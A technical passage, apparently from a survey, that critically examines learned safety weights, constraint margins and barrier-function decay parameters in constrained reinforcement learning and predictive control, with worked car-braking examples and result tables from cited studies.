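and moves the limit so as to increase this score. That looks like a sign error, because a high score means a dangerous policy that earns little. But Honari and colleagues did this deliberately, because they want the limit to reflect the policy's worst case.

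Applying the chain rule to one round shows that the limit gets stricter if becoming more dangerous would still gain the policy more reward than it loses in penalties, and looser if the penalties would outweigh the reward. This is a sensible way to balance training, but it means that training sets the acceptable level of danger, which the people responsible would normally decide. A policy that meets its limit at the end of training may do so partly because the limit moved.

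Results were mixed across five simulated tasks. The table compares the learned limit with one the researchers tuned by hand, using the same underlying method for both. The violation rate is the share of training episodes that ended in a violation.

| Task | Hand-tuned limit: return | Violations | Learned limit: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid moving forward | 956 | 42% | 813 | 49% |
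| Mobile arm closing a drawer | 2.2 | 69% | 63.1 | 20% |
| Car circling between walls | 11.7 | 10% | 13.8 | 31% |
| Arm pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 66% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| Hand turning an egg | 128.7 | 21% | 115.4 | 11% |

The learned limit led to fewer violations in three tasks and more in two, and the car's violation rate tripled. The large gain on the box task is partly due to a weak comparison. Another method with a hand-tuned limit earned 7.6 on that task, with violations in 0.7% of episodes.

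Honari and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pour coffee from a mug into a cup, counting collisions and spills as violations. The reward depended only on the mug's position and tilt, but the arm still learned to move smoothly, presumably because jerky movements spill coffee. It performed about as well as versions trained in simulation. The practical benefit is that nobody had to find a suitable limit by trial and error on expensive hardware. But Meta SAC-Lag, like MetaL, applies one multiplier to every state, and it has only one limit.

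### When the outer loop minimises the weighted loss

An outer loop can also train a network that sets a weight for each state, but the obvious outer loss, the same weighted sum as the inner loss, fails. In the car example, that sum is a² + w(400 − 100a). After one inner step with w at 0.05, it is 4.41 + 0.05 × 190 = 13.91. With w at 0.06, it is 4.84 + 0.06 × 180 = 15.64. The car brakes harder at the higher weight, but the outer loss rises because the higher weight multiplies a crash term that has only fallen from 190 to 180. The outer loop therefore lowers w.

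Liu, James and colleagues (2022) warn of this in a different setting. Their method, *Auto-Lambda*, learns how much each of several image-recognition tasks should count in training. They apply the learned weights only to the training loss, because if the outer loss used them too, training would easily reach the trivial solution in which every weight is zero.

Making the weights on safety and performance add up to 1 rules out that solution, but the problem doesn't go away. Consider an AI agent that hands subtasks to other agents. In each state s, its policy chooses how much authority a to hand over. At a = 0 a person keeps control, and at a = 1 the sub-agent acts alone. A network outputs a safety weight λ(s) between 0 and 1, and the policy minimises the average over states of

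λ(s) S + (1 − λ(s)) E

where S is the safety loss, such as the chance of harm, and E is the efficiency loss, such as delay. Suppose that the outer loop trains the network to minimise the same sum on fresh cases, in the hope that λ(s) will rise with risk.

The following analysis of that design is original and unpublished, but it uses only standard facts about optimisation. For a single state, let V(λ) be the lowest value of λS + (1 − λ)E that any policy can reach. Each policy has a fixed S and E in that state, so its weighted loss is a straight line in λ, running from E at λ = 0 to S at λ = 1. V follows the lowest of these lines at each λ, so it is concave, meaning it may bend downwards but never upwards. Its slope is S − E for whichever policy is best at that λ.

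A concave curve on an interval is lowest at one of the ends. V equals the lowest achievable E at λ = 0 and the lowest achievable S at λ = 1. The best λ for the outer loop is therefore 1 if harm can be brought lower than inefficiency, and 0 if inefficiency can be brought lower. If the lowest achievable E is 0.10 and the lowest achievable S is 0.01, the minimum is at λ = 1. If the lowest achievable S is instead 0.30, because the situation is dangerous whatever anyone does, the minimum is at λ = 0, and safety gets no weight in the dangerous situation.

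A numerical example shows the effect on the policy. In both cases, λ starts at 0.5 and the policy responds perfectly to the weight, which here means that a = 1 − λ.

| | Routine case | Dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety loss S | 0.01 + 0.5a² | 0.30 + 0.5a² |
| Efficiency loss E | 0.10 + 0.5(1 − a)² | 0.10 + 0.5(1 − a)² |
| S at the start (λ = 0.5, a = 0.5) | 0.135 | 0.425 |
| Slope S − E at the start | −0.09 | +0.20 |
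| λ after outer training | 1 | 0 |
| Authority handed over | None | All |
| Final S | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The person ends up doing all the routine work, and the sub-agent acts alone in the dangerous case. The starting value also matters, because the outer loop only follows the local slope. In the dangerous case, a weight that starts above 0.7 rises to 1. Counting harm more heavily doesn't help. If S is ten times as large, its lowest value in the dangerous case is 3.0, and the weight falls to 0 from any starting value below 1.

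If a policy is exactly optimal in a single state, a higher λ provably never makes it less safe. (A less safe policy could be chosen at the higher weight only if it were more efficient, but then it would already have been chosen at the lower weight, where efficiency counts for more.) This result gives no reason to expect λ to rise with risk, because it covers how the policy responds to the weight, not which weight the outer loop will choose.

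Adding a hard requirement to the inner loop, such as a minimum probability of a safe outcome, limits how bad the policy can get, but the weight can still go to zero. The requirement removes some policies from the comparison. V is still the lowest of a set of straight lines, so its minimum is still at an endpoint.

A fixed cap on authority in dangerous situations works the same way. With a cap of 0.5 in the dangerous case, the final S is 0.425 instead of 0.80. But the lowest achievable E is then 0.225, which is still below 0.30. λ therefore goes to zero as before, and all the protection comes from the cap. Someone also has to identify the situation as dangerous before applying the cap, which is the judgement the network was supposed to make.

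The analysis assumes that the software computes S and E separately for each case. If it multiplies every λ(s) by losses averaged over all cases, only the network's average output affects the sum. Training then gives the network no information about which cases are dangerous, and pushes the weight towards the same extreme in every case. In real networks, the weight may not reach 0 or 1, because training ends early or because similar states share parameters. But where the slope has the wrong sign, more training makes the weight worse.

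### Outer objectives that avoid this

Dual ascent avoids the problem because it maximises over the weight. In the delegation example with a limit d on harm, the policy minimises E + μ(S − d), and the outer update moves the multiplier μ up the slope, S − d. The lowest value the policy can achieve is again a concave function of μ, so ascent moves μ towards the maximum from any starting point, whereas descent would push μ to one end of its range.

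Dual ascent also works with a weight between 0 and 1, because minimising E + μS gives the same policy as minimising λS + (1 − λ)E with λ = μ/(1 + μ). For example, a multiplier of 3 corresponds to a weight of 0.75. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar normalisation, which keeps the policy's updates stable, alongside the usual dual update for the multipliers.

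With a limit of 0.35 on S in each state, dual ascent in the example gives a weight λ of about 0.18 in the routine case and 0.68 in the dangerous one. The agent hands over 82% of its authority in the routine case and 32% in the dangerous one. With a limit of 0.2, no choice is safe enough in the dangerous case, so μ grows without bound, λ approaches 1 and the person keeps control. Multiplier networks approximate the same rule.

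Dual ascent can also push the multiplier to extremes. Yu, Song and colleagues point out that for a policy that doesn't change, the best multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value when it is above. This can cause oscillation, but a policy that exceeds its limit gets the higher weight. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows that, for a single multiplier, the policy meets its cost limit if the multiplier stops changing on average. By contrast, an outer loop that minimises the weighted loss can settle at λ = 0 however much harm the policy causes.

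Another solution is to score the policy by a standard that the network can't change. Liu and colleagues do this with an outer loss that adds up the errors on the main tasks, each with a fixed weight of 1. On a set of indoor scenes, the learned weights improved average performance by 8.2% over separate networks for each task, while equal weights improved it by 3.6%.

A drawback of judging safety by a fixed standard is that the network may only learn a constant the designer had already chosen. If the outer loss is 0.6S + 0.4E in every state and the inner loop trains the policy perfectly, the best λ is exactly 0.6 in every state, because that makes the two objectives the same. A varying λ can do better only by compensating for flaws in the inner training, such as too few dangerous cases or a policy too simple to handle every state well. For λ to vary with danger for other reasons, the outer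 loss has to measure something different, such as whether harm exceeds a limit in each state.

The data used to compute the outer loss matter as much as its formula. In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a small network that takes in the current loss on a training image and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Their outer loss was the unweighted loss on a small set of correctly labeled images, with equal numbers from each class and only ten per class in one experiment. The network learned to give more weight to images with high losses when some classes were rare in the training data, and less when many labels were wrong.

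Both responses are reasonable, because a high loss can come from an unfamiliar class or from a wrong label. A high safety loss can similarly come from real danger or from a faulty sensor. A carefully checked set of dangerous cases could help a weighting network tell these apart, but the update raises an example's weight only if learning from that example would also help on the checked set. If a kind of danger is missing from the set, the weights of its examples depend on how closely they happen to resemble the cases in the set.

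The outer loop can also adjust the reward without changing the safety limits. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes a form of reward design in which the outer level chooses the reward's parameters to improve an objective the designer specifies. The inner level maximises that reward subject to fixed safety limits. A badly chosen reward can still make the agent slow or useless, but as long as the inner level enforces the limits, the outer level can't improve its score by relaxing them.

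## Learned cost weights and safety margins in predictive control

A predictive controller keeps its goals separate from its limits, so a network can adjust one without touching the other. At every step, the controller measures the current state and looks for the inputs that solve

minimise the sum of w · ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) over the planned steps k

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and g(xₖ) + β ≤ 0

Here x is the state, u is an input such as braking or steering, and f is the model that predicts the next state. The terms in ℓ are quantities the plan should keep small, such as distance from the intended path, and w holds their weights. The system is within its limit when g(x) ≤ 0, and the margin β tightens that limit. One of the racing controllers below solves this problem 50 times a second, planning 2.6 seconds ahead each time.

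A network can set the cost weights w or the safety margin β. The weights do not appear in the constraints, so bad weights can produce a slow or jerky plan, but not one that the constraints forbid. If β is too low, the constraints permit plans that break the real limit once the model's error is included, and changing the weights cannot rule those plans out.

### When a bad cost weight is still dangerous

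Hard constraints protect the system only if some plan satisfies them. Cost weights influence where the system goes, so bad weights can lead it to a state from which every plan violates a constraint. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, address this by requiring every plan to end in a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, every plan could end at a standstill. If the solver later finds no new plan of full length, the predictive controller plans only as far as the end of its last successful plan, and then the backup controller takes over.

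The model also has to be right. Le and Malikopoulos (2024), in *Controller Adaptation via Learning Solutions of Contextual Bayesian Optimization*, simulated an automated car that meets a human driver at a junction without signals. Their controller uses the driver's behaviour to estimate how much the driver cares about speed and smoothness, and a learned function turns the estimate into weights for the automated car. They compared it with three sets of fixed weights, in 10,000 runs each. All four controllers had the same constraint on the predicted distance between the cars.

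| Weights | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 3 | 11.6 s |
| Fixed, tuned for safety | 0 | 15.8 s |
| Fixed, tuned for speed | 204 | 11.7 s |
| Fixed, tuned for gentle acceleration | 11 | 17.5 s |

The constraint applies to predicted distances, and people don't always drive as predicted. The 204 unsafe runs probably happened because weights tuned for speed produce plans right at the edge of the constraint, where a small prediction error is enough to violate it.

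The learned weights nearly matched the speed-tuned controller's travel time, with far fewer unsafe runs. But whether they beat the safety-tuned weights depends on the collision penalty the researchers chose. The training score deducts 1 point per second of travel and up to 10,000 points for a collision. Ignoring acceleration and deducting the full penalty for each unsafe run, the learned weights lose 14.6 points per run (11.6 for travel time and 3 for unsafe runs), and the safety-tuned weights lose 15.8. With a collision penalty above 14,000, the safety-tuned weights would have scored better. Three unsafe runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

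Le and Malikopoulos then tested the learned weights on 1:24-scale robot cars, with people steering the other cars remotely. The automated car became more cautious when the human drove aggressively, and could be more aggressive when the human was cautious. This saves time, but it makes safety depend on the estimate of how the human drives. If a driver approaches slowly and then accelerates, the automated car may be using weights suited to a cautious driver.

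### Soft constraints

Many controllers use soft constraints because a hard one can leave the solver with no solution. A slack variable s ≥ 0 relaxes the limit to g(x) + β ≤ s, and the objective gains a penalty L₁s + L₂s². The planner can then break the limit when doing so improves the rest of the objective by more than the penalty. A network that sets L₁ and L₂ is therefore setting a safety weight, and the limit is no longer separate from the planner's goals.

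In the earlier example, the car travels at 20 m/s with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. The slack is the squared impact speed, and the discomfort penalty is a² as before. With the linear penalty alone, the car stops in time if L₁ is at least 0.08, the smallest sufficient weight in the first table. With the quadratic penalty alone, the car always hits the obstacle, though a larger L₂ makes the impact gentler. At L₂ = 0.01, it brakes at 3.96 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s, because a small remaining violation adds almost nothing to a quadratic penalty.

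### A margin on a wet road

Now suppose the planner's weights favour speed, so the car brakes as late as its constraint allows. In the model, the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the car stops in 40 metres, so it starts braking 40 + β metres from the obstacle. But the road is wet, so the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and the car needs 50 metres. Its squared speed at the obstacle is 400 − 8(40 + β), or zero if it stops in time.

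| Margin β | Braking starts at | Result on the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 40 m | hits at 8.9 m/s |
| 2 m | 42 m | hits at 8 m/s |
| 5 m | 45 m | hits at 6.3 m/s |
| 8 m | 48 m | hits at 4 m/s |
| 10 m | 50 m | stops just in time |

Replanning doesn't help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. With a margin of 2 metres, the planner's own model begins to predict a collision only when the car is 32 metres away and still travelling at about 18 m/s.

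The same small margin would do no harm with weights that favour a smooth ride. Such a planner might start braking 100 metres away and need only about 2 m/s² of deceleration to stop 2 metres short of the obstacle, which is easy on the wet road. So the weights affect how much the car relies on its margin, and a margin that passed its tests with one set of weights may be too small with another.

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) states the general condition for a network whose output approximates a predictive controller's input. The network's output is always permissible if the planner uses a reduced range of inputs and that range plus the largest assumed error still fits inside the real range. For example, if the real range is ±5 and the planner uses 90% of it, the network may be off by up to 0.5. The theorem does not cover an error of 0.6. The car's ten-metre margin has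 the same weakness. It is enough on any road that allows braking of at least 4 m/s², but on a road that allows only 3.5 m/s² the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. To set β well, a network would have to estimate from its inputs how wrong the model is.

### Choosing from a catalogue of tested weights

Letting a network pick only from sets of weights that have already passed a test can keep it from choosing dangerous ones. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* does this for a simulated full-size Volkswagen T7 on a racing line. Each set has values for the tracking and smoothness weights and for both slack penalties, so the network also chooses how heavily the controller penalizes breaking a soft constraint.

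The researchers built the catalogue with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to try next. They ran 450 trials and scored each set on its largest sideways deviation and its typical speed error, separately for straights and curves. They rejected any set that broke the controller's constraints or let the vehicle stray too far from the line anywhere on the training tracks. They kept 26 of the sets with the best trade-offs: 11 for straights, 11 for curves and 4 for a compromise.

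A network then picks one set every 1.6 seconds, based on the current speed, recent tracking errors and the next three seconds of the planned route. It trained for about three hours on two simulated racetracks. Once trained, it used the straight-line sets on long straights and moved through the compromise sets to the curve sets as the track bent. It achieved a better combination of sideways and speed errors than any single set in the catalogue could.

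Even with random, untrained parameters, the network performed about as well as a controller tuned by a human expert. The trained network also beat the single sets on the Las Vegas Motor Speedway, a track that neither the catalogue search nor the training had used. Further training there slightly reduced its sideways error but slightly increased its speed error.

The paper concludes that even an untrained network is guaranteed to be safe, because every set in the catalogue is safe. But the researchers tested each set on its own for a whole run, and switching between safe sets can be unsafe. Suppose a vehicle has a position error p and a heading error q. Under set A, the next p is twice the current q, and the next q is zero. Under set B, the next q is twice the current p, and the next p is zero. Either set alone removes all error within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them,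 starting with A from p = 0 and q = 1, the error doubles at every step.

Holding each set for two steps would solve the problem in this example. Slow switching helps in the same way in many real systems, and 1.6 seconds is 80 control steps in the simulation, so the danger may well be small. The good results on two tracks also count in the method's favour, but they don't cover every switch. The 26 sets allow 650 different switches, and a 110-second test run includes at most 68. The untrained network also used only part of the catalogue. The reward used in training adds little protection, because increases in sideways error beyond 0.4 metres don't affect it. A run in which a program picks the switches at random, or searches for the worst sequence, would be a much stronger test than an untrained network.

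### Free choice within bounds

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, from September 2026, removes the catalogue. Its network can set each of seven weights to any value between a lower and an upper bound, and can change them at every control step, 50 times a second.

The main advance is faster training. Once the solver has found a plan, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the plan, and so which changes would improve it. Those calculations rely on the planner's model, which may be wrong, so training still aims to improve the car's measured performance and uses the calculated direction only as a hint. One version changes the network's parameters more when the hint agrees with the ordinary reinforcement-learning update and less when it disagrees. The best versions matched ordinary reinforcement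 learning with up to 70.6% less experience.

For safety, the method relies mainly on the parts the network can't change. The model and the constraints are fixed, and none of the seven weights is a slack penalty. The bounds on the weights come from earlier tuning with fixed weights. They keep the optimisation problem well behaved, but they limit each weight separately, so the network can pick combinations that nobody has tested. Setting each weight to its upper or lower bound already gives 128 combinations. The training score also doesn't penalise rapid changes in the weights.

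The planner's model was deliberately simpler than the simulated race car. The results from two minutes on the Monza circuit show how much the weights can change behaviour when the constraints are fixed.

| Weights | Average sideways error | Largest sideways error | Peak jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by a human expert | 0.167 m | 1.50 m | 16 m/s³ |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.035 m | 0.38 m | 27 m/s³ |
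| Solver-guided reinforcement learning | 0.034 m | 0.33 m | 43 m/s³ |

Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes. The learned weights kept the car much closer to its line, which matters when a wall is near, but made the ride rougher. Two other methods, which trained only on the calculated directions, reached peak jerks of 83 and 128 m/s³. The planner limits jerk, but evidently only loosely. If such jolts would harm a passenger or a load, the designer has to tighten the limit, because the weights alone won't prevent them.

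The policies trained at Monza also drove on two circuits not used in training, Laguna Seca and Suzuka. Solver guidance was better than ordinary reinforcement learning on both. That comparison includes only learned policies, so it doesn't show whether a network outperforms good fixed weights on a new track. The same controllers have raced on real cars with weights chosen by hand-written rules, but the learned policies have driven only in simulation, because exploring the limits of a real race car would be dangerous and expensive.

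### Learning the margin from violations

If a safety margin is too small, the system breaks its limit more often than it should. *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche, 2023) uses this to learn the margin while the system runs. The designer first chooses an acceptable violation rate. The controller then tries a margin, waits for the system to settle and records at each step whether the limit holds. From these records, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, estimates how the chance of staying within the limit depends on the margin. The controller moves to the smallest margin that seems to meet the target, and occasionally tries a random one so that it doesn't miss a better value.

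Capone and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the final margin meets the target rate to within any chosen tolerance, with any chosen probability below 1. The proof assumes that the random disturbances keep the same distribution throughout, which can be unknown, and that the system settles into a steady pattern for every margin tried.

In a test of the method on a simulated power converter that was allowed to break its limit 10% of the time, the margin had settled to within one percentage point of the target after about 100 rounds of 5,500 steps each. In one sample run, violations occurred in 10.9% of steps. The average operating cost was lower than with three existing methods when the disturbances were uniformly distributed, but one of those methods did about as well when the disturbances followed a bell curve.

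Learning this way means deliberately breaking the limit, or at least risking it. The first margin in the experiment was too small, and the controller then tried random values until one worked. Some of the permitted margins were negative, which lets the planner plan beyond the real limit. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with only cautious margins and widening the range gradually. They intend this approach for systems such as building climate control, where an occasional violation is acceptable.

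The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. Suppose one stop in 100 is on a wet road, and the designer requires the car to stop in time in 99% of cases. With β = 0, the car stops in time on every dry road and hits the obstacle on every wet one, so it meets the requirement exactly. The method looks for the smallest margin that meets the target, so it would choose zero. Wabersich and Zeilinger set a stricter standard, in which the limit must hold at all times with a stated probability.

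### A margin for each situation

A safety margin that depends on the situation could be large on wet roads and small on dry ones. In *Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Look-ahead Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zarrouki, Wang and Betz (2023) trained an agent to adjust the margin for a car that follows a racing line under changing disturbances. The agent sets how strongly the planner tightens its constraints and how far ahead the planner accounts for uncertainty.

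Adjusting the factor made the car less conservative and improved its performance. Adjusting the horizon made some previously unsolvable planning problems solvable under severe disturbances. This helps because uncertainty grows with every predicted step, and the margins for distant steps can become so large that no permitted plan is left. A shorter horizon gives the car a plan to follow by ignoring distant uncertainty, which leaves the later part of the plan less protected. Neither improvement by itself shows that the car breaks its limits less often. Showing that would require counting violations, particularly under disturbances that were rare in training.

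### Margins calibrated from prediction errors

Another way to set margins is to measure how wrong the model has been. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) did this in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* for the heating of a simulated block of four flats. The controller had to keep eight zones between 19 and 24°C while buying as little electricity as possible at peak prices.

The researchers ran the learned model forward from past situations, using the recorded heating settings, and compared its predictions with what happened. For each step ahead, they noted the largest error in any zone and sorted these errors from smallest to largest. For 99% coverage with m recorded errors, the margin is the error at position 0.99(m + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors, the margin is the largest one, and with fewer, the formula gives an infinite margin. This procedure, called conformal prediction, makes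 no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

Xu and colleagues compared three controllers over a cold winter week, each with and without the margins. One solves the planning problem at every step. The other two are networks trained in advance to choose the control settings, one with a fixed model of the building and the other with a model that keeps learning alongside the policy. The researchers deliberately set up the test to encourage all three to operate near the limits. Violations are measured in degree-hours, so half a degree outside the range for two hours counts as 1.

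| Controller | Margins | Electricity bill | Violations | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning at every step | none | €222.65 | 15.3 | 1.1°C |
| Planning at every step | calibrated | €229.21 | 0.09 | 0.25°C |
| Network, fixed model | none | €196.83 | 55.4 | 1.2°C |
| Network, fixed model | calibrated | €246.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, model trained alongside | none | €199.65 | 277.1 | 1.8°C |
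| Network, model trained alongside | calibrated | €248.66 | 0 | 0 |

The margins removed nearly all violations in each case. They raised the bill by about 3% with the planner and 25% with the two networks. The planner's remaining violations may come from its soft constraints, which let it exceed a limit when the tightened problem has no solution, or from the 1% of errors that the margins don't cover.

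Calibrated margins can also become too large to use. For the network trained alongside its model, the margins grew from 1.17°C at the first step to 2.35°C at the fourth, an hour ahead. Subtracting 2.35°C from both ends of a five-degree range leaves 0.3°C. In a wider comparison of 80 versions of this controller, 76 had a permitted temperature at every step when planning one hour ahead, but only 4 did when planning two hours ahead. The fixed model had smaller errors at later steps and always left some permitted range.

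The guarantee is much weaker than the zeros in the table suggest. For the 80 versions that plan one hour ahead, the median guarantee is that at least 81.4% of 15-minute steps stay within the limits, with 99% confidence. That allows violations in about 18 of the 96 steps in a day. For the controllers with a fixed model, the median guarantee is 0%. A step counts as safe in the proof only if the predictions for all eight zones fall inside the tightened range, so many steps that are safe in practice are not counted.

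It also assumes that future errors resemble the recorded ones closely enough that their order in time wouldn't matter. A new controller can break this assumption by choosing heating settings that seldom appear in the records, where the model may be less accurate. An unusual event can break it too. If nobody left a window open in January during the recording period, the margins don't allow for it.

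## Learned settings for safety filters and for blending controllers

A safety filter is the last step before the motors, and it changes a proposed command only as much as safety requires. The command can come from any controller, including a neural network whose behaviour nobody can predict.

In a filter with a control barrier function h, the value of h is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows a command only if

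rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is the decay parameter. At every step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed command closest to the proposed one. For the car, h can be the gap to the obstacle, which shrinks at the car's speed v. The condition is then the speed cap from the first section, v ≤ α × gap.

At the boundary of the safe region, h is zero, so the right-hand side is zero for any α and h may not decrease further. In theory, every positive α therefore keeps the system safe, but α also determines whether the hardware can satisfy this limit in practice.

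### When no command satisfies the filter

The gap shrinks by v metres every second, so the cap falls by αv every second, and a car driving exactly at its cap has to brake at αv to stay within it.

| Decay parameter α | Gap at which a car at 20 m/s reaches the cap | Braking needed | Result if the car can brake at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 m | 2 m/s² | stays under the cap |
| 0.25 | 80 m | 5 m/s² | only just stays under the cap |
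| 0.5 | 40 m | 10 m/s² | exceeds the cap, but full braking just stops it in time |
| 1 | 20 m | 20 m/s² | exceeds the cap and hits the obstacle at 14 m/s |

In the last two rows, the optimisation problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. With α at 0.5 the car could still stop, so infeasibility doesn't always mean a crash. But the filter's guarantee no longer applies, and the outcome depends on what the software does when the solver returns no solution.

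Lower values of α make the car approach the obstacle more slowly. It takes about 30 seconds to get from 200 metres to 10 metres away with α at 0.1, and about 14 seconds with α at 0.25.

The largest α the brakes can support is 5/v, which is 0.25 at 20 m/s but 1 at 5 m/s. This is a good reason to let α vary with the situation. But lowering α is more cautious only if the system does it early enough. Suppose the car is 50 metres away at 20 m/s with α at 0.5, so its speed cap is 25 m/s. If a network lowers α to 0.25, the cap drops to 12.5 m/s. The car is suddenly 7.5 m/s too fast, and no command can correct that at once, although the car could still stop with 10 metres to spare.

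Brakes change the gap only by changing the speed, so a real filter for the car needs a second condition that limits how quickly the speed may approach the cap. This condition has its own decay parameter. With that parameter at 1 and α at 0.25, the car starts braking gently at 100 metres instead of sharply at 80. Several of the robots below have two decay parameters for this reason.

### Networks that output the decay parameter

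Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, make the filter the final layer of a neural network. The earlier layers take in features such as an obstacle's position and speed. They output a reference command and a positive multiplier p for each decay term, so the condition becomes

rate of change of h ≥ −pαh

The final layer then solves the filter's optimisation problem. The solution's optimality conditions show how a small change in p would alter the final command, so gradient descent can train all the layers together to imitate a reference controller. If that controller passes closer to obstacles than the filter allows, training can push p upward.

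Xiao and colleagues call the result a safety guarantee because the condition still forbids any movement into danger when h is zero. The guarantee assumes that the model of the system is right and that the optimisation problem has a solution. However, the method only requires p to be positive and to change smoothly with the input. If the car's α is 0.25 and the network outputs p = 4 at 20 m/s, the condition requires braking of 20 m/s².

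Other researchers train the network by reinforcement learning, using reward instead of a reference controller. Kim and colleagues describe such tuners for robots that have to avoid one another and for navigation in unknown surroundings. They consider the results promising because the tuners make filters less overcautious. However, they object that the network produces a single output with no measure of how reliable it is, a problem BarrierNet shares. The network may output a value that soon leaves the filter without a permissible command.

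### Scoring candidates with Online Adaptive CBF

Kim and colleagues propose a method, first posted in 2025 and since revised, in which the network takes in the situation and a candidate value of α. It predicts what would happen if the filter kept that value for a set time, but doesn't choose the value itself.

The training data come from simulated runs. For each run, the researchers randomly draw a starting state, a set of obstacles and a candidate value, then record a safety loss and the time the robot spent moving below a minimum speed. The safety loss depends on how close the robot came to breaking the filter's condition, and it exceeds a fixed threshold if the robot broke the condition at any moment. Runs that crash or become infeasible get a very large safety loss, so the network also learns from failures.

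While running, the system draws a batch of candidates near the current value. It first discards any that would immediately put the robot over its limit, as lowering α to 0.25 did in the car example. It then puts the remaining candidates through two tests.

The first test measures how much four networks, trained from different random starting points, disagree. Each network predicts a bell curve for the safety loss and another for the slow time, and if the predictions differ too much, the system discards the candidate. To set the threshold, the researchers measured disagreement on 200,000 simulated runs per robot that they had kept out of training. They chose it so that, with a probability of at least 95%, disagreement stays below it throughout a new run of the same kind. This method is called conformal prediction, and Xu and colleagues used it to set heating margins.

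For the second test, the system calculates the average of the worst 1% of safety losses predicted by each network, which for a bell curve is the mean plus about 2.67 standard deviations. This average must be below the safety threshold for all four networks. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the predicted mean is 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of the worst 1% is 0.87 and the candidate passes. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 1.13 and the candidate fails, even though its expected loss is the same.

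The system picks the remaining candidate with the least predicted slow time. In a simulated landing, an aircraft that can hover and fly forwards approached an obstacle at 20 m/s. A low fixed setting made it climb steeply to lose speed, and landing took 13.45 seconds. A high fixed setting became infeasible, and the aircraft crashed. The adaptive method kept the parameters low at first, raised them as the aircraft slowed, and landed it in 9.95 seconds. The car example shows the same pattern, since the brakes can support a larger α at lower speeds.

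### Results in simulation

Kim and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 cases per robot, with 24 to 60 obstacles and varying sensor noise. Each cell gives the percentages of cases in which the robot reached its goal, in which it collided or left its permitted area, and in which it had no permissible command. In the remaining cases, time ran out.

| Method | Wheeled robot | Planar drone | 3D drone | Car-like robot |
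|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed setting | 22.7 / 42.9 / 20.1 | 0 / 2.6 / 96.5 | 14.7 / 0 / 81.2 | 3.6 / 93.0 / 3.3 |
| High fixed setting | 16.7 / 0.3 / 82.5 | 1.6 / 1.3 / 37.5 | 46.4 / 0 / 46.7 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| BarrierNet | 15.1 / 65.9 / 6.7 | 0 / 4.4 / 95.6 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 1.0 / 98.5 / 0.5 |
| Online Adaptive CBF | 93.6 / 0 / 0 | 96.7 / 0 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 0 / 0.6 |

The adaptive method had no collisions in 4,000 cases, 1,000 for each robot. For each robot, this is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3% in conditions like those of the test. The low fixed setting also did badly, which confirms that a low decay parameter isn't safe in itself.

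The gap between the methods is so large partly because the comparisons are weak. The fixed settings for the planar drone were 0.01 and 0.99, close to the ends of the range, and the table has no fixed value in between, which an engineer would normally look for. A method without learning also did well on the 3D drone. Its solver sets the decay parameter while planning ahead, and the method reached the goal in 93.1% of cases without a collision. On the wheeled robot, though, it collided in 59.4% of cases.

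The BarrierNet results come from a version that Kim and colleagues built themselves. They trained it without hard limits on the robot's inputs but imposed them in the tests. They also trained it only on runs that had safely reached the goal, so it had little chance to learn which settings the hardware can't support. The results are a clear warning about training a network this way, but they don't show that every network that outputs α directly would fail as often.

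The adaptive method did almost as well on three of the robots when its networks used only the closest obstacle as input instead of all of them. The paper reports no run that leaves out either the disagreement test or the tail-risk test, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the lack of collisions.

### What the tests do not guarantee

Kim and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe forever if every value it adopts is actually valid for the set time and it adopts a new one before that time is up. But the tests only show that the networks predict a value will be valid. The tail-risk test limits the chance of a high loss according to the bell curves the networks predict, which can be wrong.

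Calibration guarantees that the disagreement test will reject at most about 5% of familiar runs, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar runs the test will accept, which is the error that matters most for safety. A test that never rejected anything would meet the guarantee. In an unfamiliar situation, the test works only if the four networks happen to disagree, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

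Sometimes every candidate is rejected. This can happen because the situation is unlike the training data, the candidates are all poor, or the thresholds are too strict. The system then gradually lowers the current decay parameters, which usually makes the robot more cautious. Kim and colleagues state that this carries no safety guarantee. For the car at 50 metres, for example, lowering α to 0.25 leaves the filter without a permissible command in a situation the networks have already failed to assess. A proven backup controller would be a better response, but Kim and colleagues note that building one can be as hard as finding a valid barrier function.

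### Learning the model error instead

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to learn how the real system differs from its model, for example because of wind, and leaves the decay parameter alone. Conformal prediction bounds the network's remaining error, giving more weight to recent errors. The filter then requires its condition to hold for every model error within that bound.

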